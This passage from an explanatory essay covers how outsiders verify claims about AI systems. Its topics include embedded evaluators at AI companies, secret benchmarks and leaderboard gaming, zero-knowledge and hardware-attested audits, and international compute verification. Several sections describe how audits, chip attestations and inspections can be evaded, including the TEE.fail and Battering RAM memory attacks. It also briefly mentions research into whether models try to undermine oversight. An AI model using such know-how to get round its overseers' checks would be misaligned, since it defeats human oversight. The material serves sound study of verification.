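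Testing the model itself would probably not help. Jie Zhang and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that a model may assign a text a high probability because it was trained on similar ones. Ruling this out would require a copy of the model trained without that text, and normally none exists. An author can prepare for this problem. Suppose Buckmaster had picked one of 1,000 equally plausible strings of characters at random and hidden it in his drafts. A model that wasn't trained on the drafts would have a one in 1,000 chance of ranking that string as the most likely. But to run this test, he would have needed the probabilities from an unreleased model, and de-identification might have removed the string.

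### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have been more willing to open their records when the subject is safety. In early 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers.

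METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material METR received: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where private evidence had informed its conclusions, so readers could see which conclusions they could not check themselves.

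In the autumn, two companies went further. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access, and the company announced a pilot with four assessors on 16 November.

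| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessment, with employee-like access | Agreed separately with each. Apollo Research studies whether models try to undermine oversight; Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| People and time | Six staff | Apollo: six staff for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
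| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information. METR can say that it did, and whether its findings depended on the missing material | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |
| Delay | METR published its October assessment on 5 November | OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance, and its protocols include disclosure periods before publication |
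| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish. Transluce may not report results on models that only OpenAI uses |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) report the staff numbers and the limits on Anthropic's powers. Most of the details for OpenAI come from two of its assessors, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's other two assessors, Goodfire and METR, also work within scopes they agreed with the company.

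OpenAI's pilot falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, though he welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

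The most important restriction on Transluce is probably that it may publish only what it learns about released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent. Its staff will also examine at least one internal model. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. Transluce has also promised to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

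METR's first assessment under the new arrangement at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible, was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR's pilot earlier in the year had reported almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Evaluators may now have access to much more evidence than before, with little of the increase reaching readers.

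METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator with the same access might well have disagreed.

These terms could change quickly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced another such arrangement, acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. There was also no settled way to fund them, and funding affects how independent they can be. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.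 A test that a second team can repeat is more valuable than one team's impressions, even if that team had extensive access.

### Secret test questions

Some checks need test questions that the AI company can't see. If the questions are public, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then do well by remembering the answers. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI looked for this in 2024 by writing about 1,200 new questions to match GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions, though the leading ones showed little sign of memorisation.

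Test makers can prevent this by keeping their questions secret, but then outsiders can't check the questions, the answer key or the scores. Auditors found the mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read its questions and answers.

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. At first, no model solved more than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the test, and in January 2025 it confirmed that OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

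Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that this had been a mistake. He said that a contract had prevented Epoch from saying anything earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch also began creating 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

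If a model does much better on problems its developer has seen than on similar problems the developer hasn't seen, information about the seen problems has probably leaked into the model. But a test with only 50 unseen problems can reveal only a large difference. If a model would solve 25% of such problems in the long run, its score on a random 50 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so any score from 13% to 37% would be unremarkable. A leak that raised its score on the seen problems to 35% could easily go unnoticed.

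In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it solved about 10% of the problems. It could have scored lower than the announced result without any cheating by OpenAI, because the released model differed from the announced one, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. People with access to all the problems and both models could have tested these explanations separately, but almost nobody had that access.

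Chatbot Arena, a website now run by the company LMArena, uses fresh questions instead of secret ones. Visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued that a few large companies had an unfair advantage. These companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models shared 30%. In an experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

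Private testing can raise a score by luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will on average be about 10 points too high. New votes after the release gradually correct this if the company releases the version it tested. Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the experimental one that had come second on the site, and the downloadable version later ranked around 32nd.

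LMArena replied that any company could ask for private tests, and that it isn't unfair if one chooses to run more than another. It disputed the figures for open models. It also objected that the training experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, not visitors' votes. The last objection is reasonable, since a model that scores well with an AI judge may not do as well with people. But LMArena had the complete records of votes and private tests, while Singh and colleagues had to estimate some of their figures, partly by asking anonymous models which company had made them.

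### What the law can open

These examiners all relied on the consent of whoever held the records. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act can remove the need for that consent when the records belong to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can demand data and explanations of how a platform's algorithms work. Researchers can also obtain private data if a national regulator approves them and their project. To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results for free.

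A company can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would expose trade secrets or weaken security. It then has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Researchers are in a stronger position here than Transluce is at OpenAI, where the company decides. The procedure for private data became available only in October 2025. Less than two months later, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

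Article 40 would not help Buckmaster. It covers an AI developer only if the Commission has designated one of its services, and the research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. A dispute over who first had a mathematical idea doesn't qualify. The EU's AI Act separately allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to them, including their source code, but it doesn't give outside researchers this power.

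California's AB 2013 instead requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It must cover, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Anyone can read the summary, but Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that it is often very hard, and sometimes impossible, to tell from the model whether the summary is true.

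A model can memorise a text without repeating it, so failing to extract the text doesn't show that the developer left it out. The same content may also appear in several sources. Some facts leave no trace in the model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or what the developer paid the workers who labelled it. Shen and colleagues suggest that the first sign of a false summary may come from a data supplier or worker who knows it is false.

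A company disclosing its training data might list data that it didn't use, or leave out data that it did. To check for falsely listed data, an examiner who has that data can compare the probability the model assigns to it with the probability it assigns to similar material from elsewhere. Omissions are much harder to detect, because the examiner has to guess what is missing before testing for it. A company with something to hide would be far more likely to leave data out than to list data it didn't use.

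Shen and colleagues describe an intermediate form of access, in which a company answers yes or no when someone asks whether a given document was in its training data. This would suit someone in Buckmaster's position, who could submit his drafts without seeing anybody else's. He would still have to trust the answer, unless the company backed it with a cryptographic proof. It would also be hard to decide what counts as a match if the company had trained on a summary or a rewritten version. AB 2013 doesn't require this kind of access, and it applies only to systems that a developer makes available to the public, so it didn't cover the internal model that found the proof.

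A lawsuit can give outsiders access to more of a company's records than a disclosure law can. In its copyright case against OpenAI, the *New York Times* obtained permission for its experts to search the training data on isolated computers that OpenAI provided. The newspaper's side had spent more than 150 hours searching by November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the search results. A year later, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Buckmaster could seek the Codex logs in the same way, but he would first need a legal claim against OpenAI, and he has said he isn't accusing anyone of anything.

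## Passing on the result of a restricted check

When experts search a company's private records, or a laboratory tests a secret molecule, everyone else has to trust their report of the result. For calculations, zero-knowledge proofs remove this need by letting the owner of hidden data prove what a known program returns when run on that data. They can't do the same for a physician's judgment or a toxicity test, because nobody can write either out as a set of equations.

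In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that a check that depends on such an outside answer cannot in general keep the data hidden, but can if whoever supplies the answers also signs them.

They give two examples. In one, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and drafts an assessment that she is fit to work at heights. Her employer needs to know whether the assessment is sound but shouldn't see her records, and a physician can't judge the assessment without reading them. In the other, a company has used AI to design a drug and wants to sell a share in it. A prospective partner could run its own assay, a laboratory test of what the molecule does, but it would need a sample. A chemist with a sample can work out the molecule's structure, which is the trade secret.

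### Why the verifier has to learn the secret

The impossibility proof simplifies the drug example to a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, where 0 means that the molecule passed. The company claims that some molecule passes every test and keeps secret which one. Anyone can order a test, but they have to name the molecule.

Each entry in the table is random, like a coin toss. With *m* tests there are 2^*m* rows, and each has a 2^−*m* chance of being all zeros, so on average the table contains one such row. With 100 tests, someone who tried a billion molecules without help would have less than a one in 10^21 chance of finding one.

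Here is a small table with three tests. No row is all zeros, so the company's claim is false.

| Molecule | Real results | Results the cheat uses |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 010 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 011 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 0 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |

Suppose a protocol lets an honest company convince a partner without revealing its molecule. A dishonest company picks a row at random, say 101, and runs the honest company's software on it. Whenever the software requests a test result for 101, the company enters a zero, and it answers all other requests truthfully. The partner can order real tests.

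In a second world, 101 does pass every test. An honest company there would send the partner the same messages, and the real test results would differ only in row 101. A partner that never tests 101 therefore sees the same things in both worlds and must reach the same verdict. But a good protocol has to accept the claim in one world and reject it in the other, so the partner must test 101, and it can't order that test without knowing the molecule.

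The partner could test eight molecules itself, but not 2^100. If it can identify the right one among 2^100, it must have learned it from the company's messages, and the protocol has failed to keep the secret.

A protocol can fail by rejecting an honest company, accepting a cheat or giving away the row. Chiesa and colleagues proved that for large tables the probabilities of these failures must add up to at least 0.36, which is roughly the chance that a random table has no all-zero row. A protocol that rarely makes the first two mistakes must therefore often give away the row. Giving the partner much more time than the check takes doesn't help, as long as the partner can't search the whole table.

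### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes the outside source is a random oracle, meaning each answer is random and independent of the others. But real molecules with similar structures often behave alike, so a partner might learn something useful by testing a harmless relative of the secret drug. The theorem rules out a private method that works for every check, but one may still exist for a particular check.

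An inspector can sometimes test a physical object without knowing how it is built. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that a nuclear warhead matches a reference warhead without revealing the design of either. The inspector fires neutrons at both, and detectors count how many pass through at each spot. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If a genuine warhead lets 700 neutrons through at one spot, the owner loads 300 there, and the inspector reads 1,000 at that spot and at every other. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead, so the owner can't tailor the counts to a fake. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes.

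Debate between two AI systems, by contrast, doesn't avoid the theorem's limit. If both debaters know the secret molecule, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only one knows it, the judge and the other debater may cooperate, so their combined knowledge must not reveal the secret. But together they act as a single partner that questions the company and orders tests, and the earlier argument shows that such a partner has to learn the row. This argument covers all debates except those in which even the honest opponent would need an impractical amount of computing.

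Researchers had found that debate can save a judge much work. A judge can also need only a few questions when a few wrong answers wouldn't change the conclusion. Neither approach protects the secret here, because even one question can reveal the whole molecule.

### One assay, from sample to proof

A digital signature removes this obstacle. The laboratory creates a secret key for signing and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check its signatures. It then signs each result together with the question it answers. The cheat in the example could still claim that molecule 101 had passed, but couldn't produce the laboratory's signature on the false result. The partner can therefore check whether a result is genuine without ordering a test.

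Suppose a company says its drug binds to a target at a concentration below 10 nanomolar, where a lower number means tighter binding. The company publishes a commitment to the drug's structure, then sends a laboratory the structure and a sample. The laboratory measures 4 nanomolar and signs a statement containing the structure, the name of the test and the result.

Forwarding this statement to the partner would reveal the structure, so the company keeps the statement and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has one with a valid signature, that the structure in it matches the commitment, and that the result is below 10. Checking these conditions is an ordinary calculation, so the usual methods for zero-knowledge proofs work. The partner learns that the drug met the threshold, but not that the result was 4. Without the commitment, the company could use a signed result for some other molecule.

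Chiesa and colleagues proved that this works for every check that consults an oracle, if the signatures are secure and nobody can find two inputs that give the same output under a certain hash function. In their protocol the partner sends random challenges, as Bob did in Schnorr's. A single pass guarantees only that a cheat fails about a quarter of the time, but a cheat's chance of surviving 128 passes is about one in 10^16.

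Again, a recording would convince nobody else, so the company would have to repeat the proof for each new reader. It could use Fiat and Shamir's method to publish a single proof for everyone, but that would add the method's weaknesses to the laboratory's.

### What the signer can get wrong

The partner now depends on the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to protect its key. The laboratory also learns the molecule, so the company has to trust it to keep the molecule secret. Anyone who stole the key could sign any result. Readers would then have trouble telling which proofs to discard, since each proof hides the signed statements it relies on.

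An honest laboratory can also sign something misleading if it doesn't confirm that the powder it receives is the molecule the company named, because the company could have sent a well-known drug instead. The dispute over the A-Lab's materials showed how hard it can be to identify a powder.

Repeated tests are another problem, because real assays vary, while the oracle in the theorem always gives the same answer to the same question. If a useless molecule has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that pays for 20 independent runs has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass. It could then build a valid proof from that result and never mention the other 19 runs. The laboratory could prevent this by signing the number of runs along with the results.

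For a single assay, it would be easier for the laboratory to sign a statement that the molecule behind the commitment had passed, and nobody would need a zero-knowledge proof. The proof is more useful when a conclusion combines answers from several people. An employee's assessment might depend on answers from a heart specialist, an optician and a neurologist, none of whom can vouch for the whole assessment. She could then prove that, under a published rule, their signed answers make her "fit to work at heights".

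A published rule could also require two laboratories to agree about a drug, which would protect readers from one dishonest or careless signer. But the company would then have to reveal its molecule to both.

### Chips that sign their own work

When the oracle is a program or a database, a chip can do the signing. Many modern processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the chip encrypts so the machine's owner can't read it. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check this signed report, called an attestation, against the software they expected. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the manufacturer's system for issuing keys.

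*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test a model without showing it to the auditor. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test questions, and both send them to the isolated environment. The program there runs the test, releases the overall result and signs it together with hashes of the model, the questions and the test code. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them. A customer can later ask for an attestation that the model answering her is the one that was tested.

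Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's cloud. It was slow, mostly because it used ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that usually run AI models:

| | Isolated environment | Ordinary graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Words or word-pieces per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

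The model on the graphics chip was not compressed, which probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics chips that support isolation.

Users of the prototype have to trust Amazon, which made the secure hardware. The researchers suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which signature to believe. But every additional machine receives the secret model, and a flaw in any of them could leak it.

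In 2025 researchers showed that such flaws can be exploited in practice. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker inserts a small device between a computer's memory and its socket. Both work because the chip always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. In TEE.fail, the attacker uses patterns in the encrypted traffic to recover secrets. Fixing the weakness would require changing the hardware.

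The attacks require physical access to the machine, so a guarded data centre is harder to attack. That helps a customer who fears outside hackers. But if an AI company audits its own model in its own data centre, the audit is supposed to guard against the company itself, which controls physical access to the machines. An audit on another organisation's machines would be more convincing.

The signed program could be an AI system. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs inside secure hardware, searches one party's private data and answers another party's questions about that data. Anyone can read the auditor's code, and its memory lasts for only one exchange. Such an auditor could search OpenAI's logs for Buckmaster and Alpöge's ideas without showing the logs to the mathematicians or their drafts to OpenAI. But the attestation would show only which program ran on which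 files, not whether OpenAI had supplied all its logs.

### Audits without a trusted chip

A company can avoid relying on a chip manufacturer if its audit is an ordinary calculation. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called ZkAudit. The developer commits to its training data and final weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. A user then chooses a program that answers an audit question, such as one that searches for a copyrighted image. The developer runs the program on the hidden data and publishes the answer with a proof that anyone can check.

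The impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because the program uses no outside source. If the program had to determine whether an artist would consider two images too similar, it would need a person's judgment, and somebody would have to sign that judgment.

ZkAudit handled small models that recommend films or classify images, and the cheapest audits cost about $10 for the film models and $108 for the image models. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, who developed ZkAudit, compared it with another cryptographic method, in which several parties compute on hidden data together. They estimated that training even a small image model that way could involve sending 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of about $450,000. However, ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against deliberately corrupted training data.

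Proving how a company trained a frontier model would take far more computation. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a single step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving how a finished model performs on a test is more practical. Liang and colleagues have a method for proving a committed model's score on texts an auditor has chosen. They estimate that it would take about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens.

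The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on the size of the job and whom the readers distrust. Secure hardware can run large tests with tolerable overhead, but everyone has to trust its maker. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require that trust, but for now it suits small models and narrow questions. Xia and colleagues also mention a less computationally demanding alternative, in which several providers run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. This works if at least one provider is honest, but an outsider can't confirm the result alone, and a company would have to share its secret model with the other providers.

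### When the verifier is a rival state

Trusting a chip's maker is hardest when two hostile governments both have to accept a result. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered how states could check that rivals were obeying limits on large AI projects, those that use thousands of advanced chips for months. For example, a government might have to show that it had tested a model for dangerous abilities before using it widely. It would not want to hand over the model, and its rival would not accept its word.

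They divide the task into four parts. The inspecting state has to confirm that the other side's declared computing work happened as described, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that there are no hidden data centres. A chip's signature can't establish the last part, because even a true signed account of the chip's own work contains nothing about chips in a building that nobody declared.

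Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they computed | A rival may have designed or built the chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Both sides must trust the devices |
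| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | Small violations may hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie well |
| Intelligence work | Each state spies on the other | A third party can't easily confirm the findings |

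The first layer is the closest to a signed oracle, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's isolation and related security features. A hardware flaw often can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

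A better idea is to separate the chips that do the computing from the devices that check it. The checking devices can be simple and slow, which makes them easier to inspect. Both states would agree on one public design, watch the devices being made and take apart a random sample to look for hidden parts, so neither would have to accept a device that only the other had examined.

The states could also build a small "trusted cluster" to analyse the evidence. The inspecting state would supply and guard the computers, so it would know that they ran the right tests. The inspected state would control the room around them and everything that left it, so it would know that its model hadn't leaked. The computers might repeat a random segment of the declared training, check whether the result matched, and release only a pass or a fail. Secure hardware requires both sides to trust a manufacturer, but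 with a trusted cluster each side uses its own people to protect what it cares about.

Citizens of either country, and every other government, would still have to trust the two states. If both had a reason to hide a violation, they could both announce that the check had found none. A third country that wanted better evidence would need its own inspectors or a role in designing the devices.

Much of this is still only proposed. Nvidia and other companies sell AI chips with isolation features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Developers have also released a limited tool that signs records of how a model was trained. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. But Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that the layers based on chips and external devices could probably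 be evaded until researchers had solved a long list of problems.

More recent proposals describe devices that still have to be built and tested. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, likewise does not require chips that both sides trust. Its system would evaluate the evidence on computers with no outside connection, and would use zero-knowledge proofs only if they mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that such controls are feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

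*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require the owner of a group of chips to switch them off if inspectors can't get enough assurance about what the chips are doing. Inspectors could then visit to make sure they stay off.

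## Who checks when everyone may

Inspectors, secure chips and signed reports are ways to cope when only a few people may run a check. When anyone may run it, each person can leave the work to someone else. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was never at much risk of going unchecked, because so many people cared whether it was right. A minor lemma in one of the 719 manuscripts the company released in October is at much greater risk.

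### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes this problem as a game. Suppose *n* people rely on the same proof. Each gains *b* if at least one person checks it, and anyone who checks it loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. Each person decides whether to check without knowing what the others will do.

If everyone always checked, each person could save *c* by stopping. If nobody ever checked, any one of them could gain *b* − *c* by starting. So if they all behave alike, the only stable outcome is that each skips the check with some probability *q*, and *q* has to make checking and skipping equally attractive. A person who checks gets *b* − *c* for certain. A person who skips gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 people all skip too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1). Therefore

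*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), so *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*.

The chance that all *n* people skip is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

| People | Chance that a given person checks, if *c*/*b* = 0.1 | Chance that nobody checks, if *c*/*b* = 0.1 | Chance that nobody checks, if *c*/*b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 0.95% |
| Very many | Close to 0 | 10% | 1% |

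A larger crowd makes it more likely that nobody checks, because each person relies more on the others. On average about two people check, whether the crowd has ten members or a million. Reducing the effort of checking to a tenth has a much larger effect, cutting the chance that nobody checks at least tenfold in a crowd of any size. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* points out that a group is also more likely to get a volunteer if failure would do more damage.

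The game has other stable outcomes in which people behave differently from one another. If everybody knows that one particular person will check, the rest can safely skip, and that person has a good reason to check. Hiring a checker can produce this result, but only if she is reliable. Suppose ten users, with *c*/*b* at 0.1, learn that a hired checker does her job 80% of the time. They check less often, and the chance that nobody checks rises from 7.7% to 9.3%. If she does it 99% of the time, the users stop checking, but the chance that nobody checks falls to 1%.

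Diekmann's players care only about their own gain, are equally skilled, find checking equally burdensome, and need only one check between them. Real people differ from these players, sometimes with better results. Goeree, Holt and Smith ran the game in a laboratory for *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (2017) and found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that larger groups will end up without a volunteer more often, but in the experiment this happened less often.

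One reason may be that some people like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave a $10 bonus to all but one member of a small group, and asked who would give up a few dollars to help that person. Depending on the cost and on whether the others would learn who had paid, 15% to 36% volunteered as soon as they could, even though someone else might have paid if they had waited. If 15% of people are like this, a group of seven has a 32% chance of having none of them, while a group of a hundred almost certainly has several.

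However, when the cost of helping rose from $1 to $4, the share of people who refused even when nobody else could help went from 21% to 40%, or from 17% to 42% if the group would find out who had paid. Enthusiasts can therefore be enough for a check that takes two commands, but it is much less clear that they are enough for one that takes a specialist several months.

### Why good producers get fewer checks

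Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) coined the term "verifier's dilemma" for a similar problem in blockchains, which are public records of transactions that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum at the time, computers called miners raced to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. Miners were supposed to check each other's blocks, but nobody paid them to, and checking slowed them down in the race. If they skipped it, though, they might build on an invalid block and lose the reward when others rejected it.

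In *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) worked out an example with ten equally powerful miners, a new block every 12 seconds and 3.18 seconds of checking per block. If nine miners check and one doesn't, the one that doesn't earns about 22% more than a share proportional to its computing power. Four processors working in parallel would cut this advantage to about 12%. The researchers found the advantage was small on Ethereum at the time, but expected it to grow with larger blocks.

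On 4 July 2015 a Bitcoin miner produced an invalid block, and other miners built on it because about half of the network's computing power was adding blocks without fully checking earlier ones. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, treat this as a real instance of the verifier's dilemma.

Teutsch and Reitwießner explain why it is hard to pay people to check. A checker who earns a fee for each report can collect it by writing "correct" without looking. If she is paid only for finding errors, she has no reason to look when she expects to find none. Their proposed system, TrueBit, plants errors in about one task in a thousand and pays a jackpot to whoever finds them. The jackpot has to be about a thousand times the cost of a single check because it also has to cover all the checks that found nothing. They estimated that users would pay 5 to 50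 times the cost of the original task to have it checked.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that if checkers report only success or failure, no system of payments can make it stable for the producer and the checkers to always be honest. If the producer never cheats, a checker can save effort by reporting success every time, but once the checkers stop looking, the producer can cheat. Preventing this requires something like a planted error, which a checker can't locate without doing the work.

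The same thing happens in Diekmann's game. A user's gain from a check, *b*, is the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance that there is an error to find. Suppose a check costs $1 and an undetected error costs each user $1,000. If 1% of proofs are wrong, *b* is $10 and *c*/*b* is 0.1. A very large crowd then leaves 10% of proofs unchecked, so one proof in a thousand is both wrong and unchecked. If the producer improves until only 0.2% of proofs are wrong, *b* falls to $2 and the crowd leaves half of the proofs unchecked, so one in a thousand is still both wrong and unchecked.

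In this model, a more reliable AI system saves its users work but doesn't make them safer until errors are so rare that checking isn't worthwhile. Cheaper checks do make them safer. At ten cents a check, only one proof in ten thousand would be both wrong and unchecked. Real users don't make this calculation, but they do tend to stop checking things that have always been fine.

### Voters and their ballots

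Elections offer some of the best evidence on how often people run a check that is open to them. In many American polling places, voters make their choices on a touch screen, and a ballot-marking device prints a paper ballot for them to read and scan. If malicious software changes the printout, a later audit of the paper can't detect it, because only the voter knows what she chose.

For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two Michigan libraries in 2019 and altered one race on every ballot. The 241 participants thought they were testing a new type of voting machine.

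| What voters saw or heard | Voters | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner asking them to check | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A reminder before they voted | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing: "the paper ballot is the official record of your vote" | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing: a question about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
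| A list of candidates to vote for, and the statement about the official record | 13 | 100% | 39% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign didn't help, and 11 of the 30 voters never noticed it. The statement about the official record got nearly everyone to look, but few found the error. Voters did much better if they had a list to compare with the printout, although only 34 people received one. Those who ignored the list and voted as they liked rarely noticed the error.

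*Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) concluded that most voters can verify a printed ballot but most don't. In a later experiment, reported in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum et al., 2022), people who were required to compare their ballots with the list they had voted from made four mistakes in 1,440 contests, which supports the conclusion that voters can verify them. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* reports a study in a real polling place, without that requirement, where half of the voters did not inspect their ballots and the others spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests.

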